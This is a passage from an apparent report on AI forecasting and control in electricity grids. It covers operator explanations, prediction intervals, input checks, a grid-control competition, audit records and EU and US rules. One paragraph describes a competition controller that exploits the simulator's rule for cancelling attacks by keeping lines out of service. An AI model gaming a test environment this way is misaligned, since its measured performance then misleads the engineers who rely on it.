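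Operators at Boxberg raised a related worry about under-reliance. The dashboard let them mark an alert as false, and the developers planned to retrain the model on these responses. The operators feared that "chronic dissenters" would reject everything, and that the retrained model would then stop showing real faults to anyone on the team.

### Assistants that put explanations into words

Several groups have designed assistants that would give control-room operators more than a forecast or an alert. Marot and colleagues set out principles for one at RTE in 2020 but left building and testing a complete version to future work. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that ranks possible changes to the grid in less than three seconds and lets the operator simulate each one before choosing. Operators can then check a recommendation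 by its likely result without understanding how the program found it. The speed is useful, but it does not show whether operators choose well.

Koster and colleagues have designed a successor to GridOptions that would handle uncertain forecasts in a similar way. For the day ahead, it might show four forecasts of where lines will overload. The operator could pick two that disagree, ask for a plan for each, and have the program test each plan against the other forecast. A plan that works under both forecasts is a reasonable choice even if nobody can explain why they differ. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), the thesis behind the design, evaluates it through expert feedback. AI4REALNET has also led to AINETUS, an open-source assistant platform. According to LF Energy, its explanations and uncertainty estimates are meant to make recommendations "transparent and auditable".

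Newer assistants use language models. The US laboratory PNNL developed ChatGrid, which answers questions about the grid with maps and other visuals. Another US laboratory, NREL, proposed eGridGPT, which would suggest actions to operators and check those actions in a simulated grid. VDE (2026) reports that the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST has connected a language model to grid operators' existing software. The model can read data to help with fault analysis and documentation but cannot change anything, and people remain responsible for decisions.

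Companies are also selling or promoting such systems. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an assistant that runs studies in several control-room programs and briefs the operator on the results. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a software vendor's page, reports that California's grid operator already uses language models in daily outage management. Daily use shows that staff accept a system, but not that they notice its errors.

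Some papers on demand forecasting assume that explanations help users. *Facilitating AI and System Operator Synergy* (2024) reports more accurate day-ahead forecasts and concludes that explainability "builds trust and understanding". Even if it does, more trust would help only when the forecasts are reliable. Robin, Heistrene and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Through a User-Centric Explainable Framework*, use SHAP to help people without AI expertise distinguish more accurate prediction intervals from less accurate ones. They validated the method on demand data from Panama, which can show whether the attributions differ between good and bad forecasts. Testing whether people notice the difference would require a study with users.

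Putting an explanation into words can also remove information that people need to judge it. Dix and colleagues added a short written summary to their dashboard after interviewing the Boxberg operators, so the operators never rated it. In the summary, any anomaly score above the 75th percentile is described as "very high", so scores at the 76th and 99th percentiles get the same description, although an operator might want to respond to them differently. A language model that turned "temperature: +2,500 MW" into "cold weather is the main reason for high demand" would likewise leave out the figure that the operator needs to compare with their own estimate.

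For high-stakes work, Nguyen and colleagues suggest features that make people stop and think before accepting an answer, though they did not test any. In a control room, the assistant could ask operators to enter their own estimate before it showed them the model's forecast and explanation. An operator who expected 36,000 MW would have that number on record before reading a fluent argument for 34,000 MW. The grid operator could later calculate how much weight its staff had given to good and bad forecasts.

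## Automated controllers that act on forecasts

A control-room operator who sees the attribution "temperature: +2,500 MW" can judge whether that is enough for the coming cold. A controller, a program that changes plants' output or switches lines without waiting for a person, can do this only if programmers have specified what figure to expect and what to do if the attribution differs from it. It is much easier to write rules for a range of likely demand, a warning that the inputs are unusual, or a second forecast to use instead.

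### Following a 2,000 MW error

In the earlier invented example, the forecast for 18:00 tomorrow is 34,000 MW and demand reaches 36,000 MW. Suppose the grid also needs 2,500 MW of reserve, and that the market buys exactly enough capacity for both. With New England's deadlines for the day before, the error passes through these stages:

| Time | What the software does | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
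| Day before, from 10:30 | Clears the market for 34,000 MW plus reserve | Correct the forecast before the market clears |
| Day before, by 17:00 | Checks the chosen plants against 36,500 MW and finds no shortage | Raise the forecast or order extra plants |
| Same day, until 10:00 | Updates the forecasts | Start the plant that needs eight hours |
| Same day, 10:00 to 17:55 | Updates the forecasts as demand rises | Start faster plants or arrange imports |
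| Around 18:00 | Raises the output of running plants every few minutes | Call on reserve or ask customers to cut demand |
| Seconds later | Corrects the remaining imbalance automatically | Take over by hand if the program fails |
| If reserve runs out | Relays disconnect customers | Very little |

The afternoon check cannot reveal the error because it uses the same forecast as the market. With the right forecast, the software would have checked for 38,500 MW and ordered more plants. By 17:55, the five-minute forecast is probably close to 36,000 MW because it relies mostly on recent demand, but the dispatch software can use only plants that are already running or can start quickly. Covering the error uses 2,000 MW of the 2,500 MW reserve. If a 1,200 MW plant then fails, the grid is 700 MW short.

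The last automatic stages respond to measurements instead of the demand forecast. Automatic generation control adjusts plants' output to keep the grid's frequency and its exchanges with neighbours on target. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reports that this program often suspends itself when a measurement fails or has a bad value, and that staff then usually have to dispatch plants by hand. The paper also lists manual control among the features a new tool needs for control-room staff to accept it.

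Relays follow even simpler rules. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual rule for low voltage, which is to disconnect some customers if the voltage at certain points stays below a set limit for a set time. Engineers choose the limits in advance from typical scenarios. Other relays disconnect customers when the frequency falls because supply cannot keep up with demand, and at that stage nobody has time to read an explanation.

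### Giving software a range

A prediction interval gives the commitment software something to calculate with. Conformal prediction is a way to build one from a model's past errors, without any knowledge of how the model works. Staff collect *n* past errors, ignore their signs, and sort them from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, they take the error in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

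where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past errors and 90% coverage, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1,200 MW, the forecast of 34,000 MW becomes a range of 32,800 to 35,200 MW.

The method works because tomorrow's error, the hundredth, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking if tomorrow is a day like the others. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

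A fixed margin gives the same width on calm and unsettled days. Khan and colleagues therefore started with a range from the model itself, which is wider when the weather is uncertain, and used past data to correct its limits. For each past hour, they calculated

*E* = max(lower limit − actual, actual − upper limit)

which is positive if the outcome fell outside the range and negative if it fell inside. They sorted these values, picked one by the same rule, and added it to both sides. If the model's range were 33,000 to 35,000 MW and the chosen value 500 MW, the corrected range would be 32,500 to 35,500 MW. At the Porto solar plant, this correction brought the coverage close to its 80% target.

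Commitment software can compare such a range with the cost of a shortage. If the forecast is too high as often as it is too low, demand has about a 5% chance of exceeding the 35,200 MW limit. In the earlier example, starting the extra plant was worthwhile if the chance of needing it was above 5%. If the plants already chosen could cover only 35,000 MW plus reserve, the software would start the extra plant, because demand is more likely to exceed 35,000 MW than 35,200 MW.

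### Why the guarantee fails in unprecedented cold

The 90% guarantee requires past and future errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their probabilities. Khan and colleagues note that time series meet this condition only approximately. An unprecedented cold spell violates it badly. If all 99 past days were mild, their errors show how well the model forecasts mild days. If the model underestimates heating in severe cold, tomorrow's error may well be larger than all 99, and the real chance that demand stays inside the range could be close to zero. In the example, demand of 36,000 MW is 800 MW above the upper limit.

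The gap can be large, as it was for PJM during Winter Storm Elliott. From 1 to 22 December 2022, PJM's forecasts of daily peak demand were off by no more than 3%. A 90% range built from those 22 errors would have used the 21st smallest, which was at most 3%. The range for 23 December would have ended at about 131,000 MW, but demand reached 136,010 MW.

Adding that miss to the record would hardly have helped the next day, because a single extreme error barely moves a 90% limit, however large it is. With 23 errors, the limit would be the 22nd smallest, which still dates from before the storm. The range would again have extended by at most 3%, but the forecast for 24 December was 7.2% too low.

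Staff could use errors from cold days only, but they would need at least nine such days to set a limit at 90%. With nine, the rule picks the largest error. If there are only eight, the rule requires a ninth smallest error, which does not exist, so it cannot give a finite limit. Staff would have no errors to use for cold that has never occurred before.

Even in ordinary years, the guarantee holds on average across all days, not for each kind of day. A range that missed on the 36 coldest days of the year and was right on all the others would still have about 90% coverage. Grid operators would therefore need to check coverage separately for severe weather, when a shortage is most likely to do harm.

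### Input checks and fallback forecasts

A range based on past errors cannot show when conditions are new, so the software also needs to check the inputs. The simplest check is for impossible values. In the weather data for Porto, cloud cover should have been between 0 and 1, but Khan and colleagues found 267 values outside those limits, the largest being 31.7. They also recommend checking for missing periods and for sensors that keep repeating the same reading. The German Aerospace Center's *Artificial intelligence for the safe and secure control of critical power grids* goes further and calls for guaranteed quality of both input and output data at all times.

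A second check, which might have helped before Winter Storm Elliott, flags weather outside the range of the training data. How a model behaves beyond that range depends on its type. Models built from decision trees cannot extrapolate, so one whose coldest training day was −8°C might forecast the same demand at −15°C as at −8°C.

A program that checks each input separately can miss unusual combinations. PJM's training data included Christmas holidays and might also have included severe cold on ordinary working days, but few records would combine severe cold with a holiday. A better program would count how many past days resembled tomorrow in temperature, day type and season together, and raise a flag if it found fewer than, say, ten.

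Some errors pass all of these checks. Khan and colleagues warn that a one-hour mistake in aligning weather and power data can reduce accuracy as much as a poor choice of model, yet each value would look normal. Manipulated inputs could also distort a forecast while staying within the usual range. Cassiadoro and colleagues list cyberattacks among the obstacles to using machine learning in control rooms, and say too little research has measured how much these methods add to overall risk. Comparing independent sources, such as two weather vendors, makes mistakes and tampering easier to spot.

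When a check raises a flag, the software often switches to a fallback forecast that does not depend on the model's training, such as the previous day's demand at the same hour. But this simple forecast can be less accurate than the model's in the conditions that triggered the flag. Suppose demand at 18:00 is 32,000 MW today and will be 36,000 MW tomorrow, after a cold front arrives. If the model forecasts 34,000 MW for tomorrow, switching to today's figure would double the error from 2,000 to 4,000 MW. The previous day's demand may be a sensible substitute when a sensor is broken, but in unprecedented cold it would be safer to keep the higher of the two forecasts, add reserve and alert a person.

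The alert must also come early enough for staff to act on it, and be rare enough that they take it seriously. A check that flagged one hour in 20 would produce 438 alerts a year, and staff might start to ignore them.

### A competition in warning the operator

A 2021 competition tested whether software agents could strike this balance. It was part of "Learning to run a power network", a series in which programs operate a simulated grid. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the 2019 round used a grid with 20 lines and five generators, and the 2020 round used one with 59 lines and 22 generators. These agents mostly relieve overloaded lines by switching connections or changing plants' output, rather than forecasting demand.

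Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, added a requirement that agents in the competition warn a human operator when they were about to fail. About 100 participants entered. The organisers tested the agents on 24 simulated weeks in five-minute steps. A simulated opponent disconnected one line about once a day, for two to eight hours. An agent failed if any customers lost power.

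The operator was also simulated, as an "attention budget" of at most three points. Each warning cost one point, and the agent regained 1.5 points a day, so it took 16 hours to recover the cost of a warning. A warning counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, and 35 minutes was ideal. The agent also had to name which of three areas the trouble would come from. The alarm score for each week was:

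- 100 points if the agent kept the grid running;
- up to 100 points if it failed after a valid warning, depending on the timing, with a third taken off for naming the wrong area;
- −200 points if it failed without a valid warning.

The total score gave the alarms a weight of 30% and the cost of running the grid 70%. These are the results for the two best agents:

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
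| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Operating-cost score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Weeks completed (of 24) | 16 | 16 |
| Failures with a valid warning (of 8) | 5 | 4 |
| Warnings per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget to warn | 1.5% | 10% |

Xd_silly looked for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and sent a warning only if it found none. SupremaciaChina relied more on rules that reacted to any overload, and used up its warning budget sooner. In one January week, it sent a warning 75 minutes before failing, which was too early to count, and had no budget left for another.

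The agents were poor at naming the area. The paper gives a formula in which the score falls in a straight line as the timing gets worse, but the published scores fit a squared version:

score = 100 × [1 − ((35 − *m*) / 25)²] × *F*

where *m* is the notice in minutes and *F* is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one. For example, a warning 40 minutes ahead would score 96 with the right area and 64 with the wrong one, and the paper lists 64. On this reading, only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area.

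The agents also sent many warnings that were not followed by a failure. The daily rates and the length of each run imply roughly 80 warnings from Xd_silly and 105 from SupremaciaChina. Some of the warnings without a subsequent failure may have been reasonable, because the agent may have found a solution afterwards. An operator would still have received about 16 warnings from Xd_silly for each failure it correctly announced.

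Most of the unwarned failures happened soon after the opponent disconnected a major line, when the agents had only about ten minutes left. In a separate experiment, Marot and colleagues tried to address this by having simple agents simulate the loss of each vulnerable line in advance. Across 24 simulated months, this raised the number of successful warnings from 14 to 21 for an agent that took no action, but only from 10 to 13 for one that relieved overloads. The more capable agent's failures were harder to predict because it had already solved the obvious problems.

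Marot and colleagues did not yet consider the winning agents trustworthy enough. The competition also included no human operators, so it could not show whether an operator could understand the problem and take over within 35 minutes.

The 2022 round turned to renewable energy and carbon neutrality. By 2026, according to *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026), the scoring formula had no alarm term and gave 80% of the weight to operating the grid and 20% to using available renewable power. The paper's controller completed 189 of 208 scenarios without a learned decision rule. It simulates the effect of each possible action over the next ten minutes and ranks the actions by overloads, wasted renewable output and changes to plants' schedules. Engineers can inspect those predicted effects, so the controller is easier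 to check than a neural network that outputs only an action.

The result does not carry over directly to a real grid. The simulated opponent cancels an attack if one of its target lines in the region is already disconnected, so the controller keeps such lines out of service when the grid is lightly loaded to prevent attacks, a tactic that would not stop a storm from damaging other lines. The controller also uses a single forecast for the next hour, without a range, and its simulations leave out sudden line failures. LF Energy now offers learned agents for similar tasks in its AINETUS platform, but to support operators rather than replace them.

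### Explaining controllers that disconnect customers

Emergency load shedding leaves much less time for a warning. Researchers have proposed replacing the fixed voltage rules with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulated grid, with rewards for good outcomes. In one common form, a neural network estimates the total future reward for each possible action, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. Such a controller might disconnect fewer customers than a fixed rule, but engineers cannot tell from the network's weights why an action received the highest estimate.

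One approach is to explain a controller's actions with the methods researchers use on forecasts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (2022). Marot and colleagues describe such work as explaining actions through summary plots. *Multi-Timescale Voltage Control Method Using Limited Measurable Information* (2025), from Nagoya Institute of Technology and the utility Chubu Electric Power, does something similar for everyday voltage control. Engineers can study these plots before they install a controller or after an event, but not while the controller is disconnecting customers.

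Attributions are also harder to interpret for actions than for forecasts. In an invented example, the network scores "disconnect 200 MW" at −50 and "wait" at −80, so the controller disconnects. A low voltage favored disconnecting, because it took 40 points off that score and 70 off the score for waiting. Staff who saw an attribution for only the first score could mistake the voltage for a reason not to disconnect customers. To learn why the controller acted, they have to explain the difference between the two scores.

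Another approach replaces the neural network with a readable copy. *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains a controller, records its actions in many situations, and fits a decision tree to the record. An ordinary tree asks about one measurement at a time, such as whether the voltage at one substation is below 0.9 of its normal value. An oblique tree asks about a weighted sum, such as

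0.6 × voltage at A + 0.4 × voltage at B < 0.92

which lets a shorter tree imitate more complicated behaviour. In a test on low-voltage load shedding, the tree did better than ordinary trees and the original neural network. The researchers suggest that it could run on field devices with little computing power.

If the tree performs as well as the network, a utility can install the tree itself, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. This works only if the tree stays small, because a sum of 30 voltages would be nearly as hard to follow as the network. The paper's abstract describes the tree's performance as better than the network's in one place and comparable in another, and it reports a single case study.

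A readable rule can still fail in conditions it was not tested in. *Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency* (2026) reports that its controller handled faults in new places, communication delays of up to 0.8 seconds, and demand between 90% and 110% of a reference level. Demand on most grids changes by more than that between night and evening. A utility could let such a controller act only when demand is within the tested range, and use its existing relays at other times.

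### When more companies use AI

Most tests examine one controller at a time, although many companies make decisions on the same grid. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, simulates what happens as more of these companies adopt AI. In the paper, "operators" are companies that generate power or buy it for groups of customers, not control-room staff.

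In the simulation, the companies take turns choosing how much power to produce or use. Each wants to maximise its own payoff, and all of them lose if supply and demand don't match. A company chooses action *a* with probability

Pr(*a*) = exp[*T* · *u*(*a*)] / Σ exp[*T* · *u*(*a*′)]

where *u* is the payoff, *T* sets how strongly the company prefers the best action, and the sum covers every action *a*′ that the company considers. Good actions are most likely, but a bad one is always possible. Companies with AI consider every possible action, while those without it consider only small changes from what they are already doing.

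Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of adoption. The companies' total payoff rose steadily towards the best level when few of them used AI. It rose faster when more did, but a growing number of runs later dropped to a much worse level and stayed there. A company with AI occasionally made a large, harmful change, and the others could not always compensate.

A large mistake becomes more likely as an AI user makes more decisions. If, for illustration, each decision had a one in 1,000 chance of being a large mistake, the chance of at least one large mistake in 500 decisions would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. In 1,000 decisions, it would be 63%.

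Three other advantages of AI did not cause this problem: making decisions more often, losing communication less often, and choosing the best action more reliably. Restricting AI users to small changes also removed the drop, though the total payoff then settled somewhat below the level reached with few AI users. Grid operators could apply a similar limit to automated controllers, for example by requiring approval for any change above 200 MW in five minutes. The limit would have to allow for emergencies, when a large change may be the right response.

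RAND published the study as a working paper, without formal peer review, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model on which they based it. The simulation also leaves out line overloads and failures that spread. In it, companies without AI could not make changes large enough to compensate for the others' unexpected moves. RAND's popular account says these companies "struggled to make sense" of the moves, but the simulation does not model understanding.

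The model contains no forecasts either, so it cannot show what would happen if many companies acted on the same wrong one. Researchers could test this by giving all the simulated companies the same demand forecast, set 2,000 MW too low, and comparing the outcome with a simulation in which each company uses a different forecast.

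## What auditors and the law require

After a shortage, investigators may ask whether they can reproduce the forecast and whether staff were justified in acting on it. A grid operator with good records can reproduce a forecast even from a black-box model. Showing that staff were justified in acting on the forecast takes other evidence, which EU law will probably not require for an ordinary demand forecast.

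### Reproducing the 34,000 MW

To reproduce a forecast, an auditor runs the same model on the same inputs and compares the result with the published number. NERC raised record-keeping in its 2024 white paper on AI. For a neural demand forecast, the record would need to include:

- the trained model, with its weights and the version of the software that ran it;
- the training data and settings;
- the inputs as the model received them, before any later corrections;
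- the share of each model in the blend;
- every manual change, with its size, its reason and the name of the person who made it;
- the time of each forecast and of each decision based on it.

Suppose the record for the 34,000 MW forecast shows that staff gave one network's result of 33,400 MW a weight of 0.6 and another's result of 34,150 MW a weight of 0.4, then added 300 MW by hand:

0.6 × 33,400 + 0.4 × 34,150 + 300 = 34,000 MW

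If nobody had noted the manual change, the auditor would get 33,700 MW and couldn't tell whether the missing 300 MW came from a person, a different version of the model or a revised weather forecast. New England's published steps don't require staff to give a reason, so an auditor there might find the change but not learn why they made it.

Inputs can also change after the event. If a faulty meter reported this morning's demand as 31,000 MW and engineers later corrected it to 31,400 MW, a rerun with the corrected figure would test a forecast that nobody saw at the time. The times of forecasts matter too. If staff raised the forecast to 35,500 MW at 10:20, twenty minutes after the deadline for starting the slow plant, then without the times the control-room operator would appear to have ignored the higher figure.

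An auditor can rerun a saved model without its training data, but needs that data to check whether the next day's cold was outside the range the model was trained on. The auditor also needs the saved weights, because training the same network again from a different random start usually gives slightly different forecasts.

These records take up little space. A model that forecasts every five minutes runs 105,120 times a year. If each run used 2,184 eight-byte inputs, as many as the Karlsruhe transformer uses, a year of inputs for one region would fill about 1.8 gigabytes. Getting the records may be harder when an outside vendor runs the model, because the vendor may regard the weights as a trade secret. The grid operator would then have to secure access in the contract, before it needed an audit.

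### Justifying the forecast and the decision

Suppose the rerun gives exactly 34,000 MW. The auditor now knows that the record is complete and that nobody altered the number afterwards. But reproducing the forecast doesn't justify it, because the rerun doesn't show why the black-box model added so little for the cold front.

The grid operator could run SHAP on the saved model and report "temperature: +2,500 MW". Attributions can change with retraining or with the choice of comparison data, so this figure would be weak evidence on its own. A grid operator defending itself could also try several methods and present the explanation that looks best. It could reduce this risk by choosing the method and comparison data in advance and saving each explanation with its forecast. Even then, an explanation produced for the audit would not show what the control-room operator knew at 10:00. To establish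 that, the record would have to include which explanation, if any, was on the screen.

An auditor can often judge the decision without explaining the network. Suppose that before this forecast there had been 50 similar cold evenings, and that on four of them the model's forecast was so low that the grid would have needed an extra plant. That is a rate of 8%. With the earlier invented costs of $200,000 for starting the plant and $4 million for a shortage it would have prevented, the expected saving was

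0.08 × $4,000,000 = $320,000

which is more than the cost of starting the plant. The evidence available that morning therefore favoured starting it. The case is not overwhelming, because with only 50 evenings the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, and the break-even rate is 5%. A fair auditor might accept either decision if staff had considered the record, but would criticise staff who had never looked at it.

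This test uses only what staff could have known at the time. If the auditor included the evening of the shortage, the rate would rise to 5 in 51, or almost 10%, and the decision would look worse than it was.

With a readable model, the auditor could look up the temperature term but would still have to check it against demand on past cold evenings. Human judgement can have the opposite weakness to a black box, because it can be explained but may not be repeatable. An experienced operator could give good reasons for raising the forecast to 36,000 MW, but might choose 35,500 MW given the same information a month later.

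### Responsibility for a forecast that nobody understands

NERC also asked whether a grid operator's inability to understand a demand forecast affects its liability if the forecast leads it to commit too little generation. NERC left the question open, and the answer may differ for the organisation and the person on shift.

The organisation has a weak case for being excused, because it chose the model, could test it on past cold spells, and could hold more reserve if it had doubts. If opacity reduced liability, the organisation would also have a reason to prefer models it could not understand. Grid operators already depend on weather forecasts that nobody in the control room could recalculate. They can reasonably be expected to compare vendors and check past errors without having to understand atmospheric physics.

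A control-room operator has a better defense. An operator who was told to use the forecast, had no other number and received no warning could hardly have known that it was 2,000 MW too low. The defense is weaker if the screen showed a warning that the cold was outside the range of the training data, because an operator can respond to that without understanding the network's weights. Responsibility would then depend on which checks were available, who had the authority to act on them, and whether there was time to do so.

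If an organisation blames staff for overriding a good forecast but excuses them for following a bad one, their safest choice is to accept every forecast. Reviewing accepted forecasts as strictly as overrides would remove that incentive.

### When a forecast counts as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these systems and includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity (European Union, 2024). *Recital 55*, in the Act's preamble, suggests a narrow reading, describing safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure itself or the health and safety of people and property. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

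The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of binding amendments in force since 27 July 2026, revised the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used only for purposes such as optimising performance or improving efficiency do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

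The demand forecast is a debatable case because of the exception for dangerous failures. Staff use it mainly to run the grid economically and reliably, which sounds like optimisation, but a forecast that is far too low in severe cold could leave homes without heating. However, a forecast error alone rarely cuts off anyone's power, and even during Winter Storm Elliott plant failures mattered more.

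The Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps apply them, sides with the narrow reading. It published the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on its help desk for the Act, gives these examples for electricity:

| Use of AI | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
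|---|---|---|
| Forecasting energy demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Predicting consumption, as an assistant that gives recommendations | No | No direct safety function |
| Forecasting grid imbalances under human supervision, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Warning a control centre of likely outages | No | One precaution among several, and not essential |
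| Detecting anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | No | Only adds to the information for a decision |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown | Yes | None given |

Judging by these examples, the 34,000 MW forecast would not be high-risk. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in the imbalance forecast could mislead staff and market participants, affect grid stability and disturb the electricity supply, but still finds the link to harm too indirect.

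The two entries on anomalies are hard to tell apart because in both cases the system examines grid data and a person decides what to do. A program that warned staff about unusual demand before they shut down a line might be high-risk, even though the demand forecast it was checking would not be. That could discourage grid operators from adding the kind of warning that would have helped before Elliott.

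The draft's examples do not include the other systems described earlier. A five-minute forecast that feeds dispatch automatically lacks the human supervision in the imbalance example, although reserve and relays could still prevent a bad forecast from causing a blackout. A learned controller that disconnects customers to keep the grid from collapsing is much more likely to be high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists six safety functions that would bring a system under the rules, including preventing physical harm by directly protecting the infrastructure and limiting possible harm. A program that recommends how much reserve to hold falls somewhere between these cases, because reserve reduces the risk of blackouts but staff or other software still have to use it.

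For a system to count as high-risk, the draft also requires that the organisation using it has been designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience, according to McCann FitzGerald. The same program could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator but not at a small utility.

In July 2025, Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry association, urged the Commission to keep the rule narrow by excluding "supportive or peripheral algorithms" and warned that a broad definition would add compliance work. Its members would have to do that work, so they have an interest in a narrow rule, but the Commission's examples come close to what Eurelectric requested.

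Grid operators cannot treat the examples as settled law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The Commission also published the draft before the amended definition took effect. A court could give more weight to the exception for dangerous failures than the Commission does.

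### The duties and the 2027 deadline

If a forecasting model did count as high-risk, the grid operator and its supplier would need to keep many of the records an auditor wants. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, the requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation and record-keeping. Article 12 covers logs, Article 13 transparency and Article 14 human oversight. Logs would mainly help an auditor reproduce a forecast, while transparency and oversight matter more for whether staff could judge it and act on their doubts. The 2026 amendments did not change these three articles or Article 86, which covers the right to an explanation.

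Some of the amended provisions would help a utility that uses a model from an outside vendor. The company responsible for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers that specifies the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. If a utility needed a description of the training data to comply, it could not simply accept a vendor's refusal to provide one. The rule exempts free, open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose AI models. It is unclear whether a pre-trained forecasting network counts as one, because the category is best known for large language models.

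The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office the power to order companies to explain certain AI systems and provide access to them. These are mostly systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. That group expressly excludes safety components of electricity supply, so national authorities would supervise a high-risk forecasting model instead.

The duties for the systems in Annex III were due to start in August 2026 but now begin on 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* points out that the delay gives companies more time but does not change their obligations. Systems already in use by that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

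A neural network could keep its exemption for a long time. Utilities retrain these models routinely, which changes the weights but leaves the design largely the same. Replacing a small network with a transformer looks more like a significant change of design. If routine retraining also counted as one, almost every high-risk network would lose its exemption at the first update. Otherwise, a utility could keep a 2027 design for years, with new weights every month, and never have to comply.

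Companies that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, even if the system is not high-risk. The measures must take into account people's training and the setting in which they use the system, but the amended text does not require companies to guarantee any particular level of literacy. Control room staff might benefit from practising with past forecasts, including bad ones, to learn when the model tends to fail. NERC's survey found doubt about recognising bad answers, and this practice would address it more directly than a general course on neural networks.

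### Standards and guidance in the United States

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards are binding on the companies that run the high-voltage grid, but its white paper on AI is only advice. Rules written for conventional software can be awkward to apply to a model that changes every month. *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post by the vendor HSI, makes this point about NERC's standards for protecting critical infrastructure, which were not written with self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind. The post suggests that utilities ask who approves a model for use in operations, how they check its accuracy, and how they track updates. HSI has a commercial interest in the subject, but the questions are sensible. For example, if a network retrains itself after staff approve it, they should know whether the approval still applies.

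Federal agencies have also issued advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and equipment that monitor and control physical processes. Nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The document is guidance, so a utility that ignored it would not break a rule, although an investigator might still ask why.

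One of the guidance's four principles is to understand the particular risks that AI brings to these systems, according to CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025). The introduction to the web version, CISA's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, gives models that drift over time and the bypassing of safety processes as examples.

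Drift and bypass could both affect a demand forecast. Drift occurs when conditions change and a model gradually stops fitting them. If rooftop solar kept growing, a network's midday forecasts might be 100 MW too high on average in one spring and 400 MW too high in the next, even though nobody had changed the model. Staff could see this by plotting the average signed error each month. A bypass could occur if a check flagged tomorrow's cold as outside the training data, but the commitment software still used the 34,000 MW forecast. Even a perfect explanation of the network's output would not reveal that failure, but an auditor would find it in the log of warnings and decisions.
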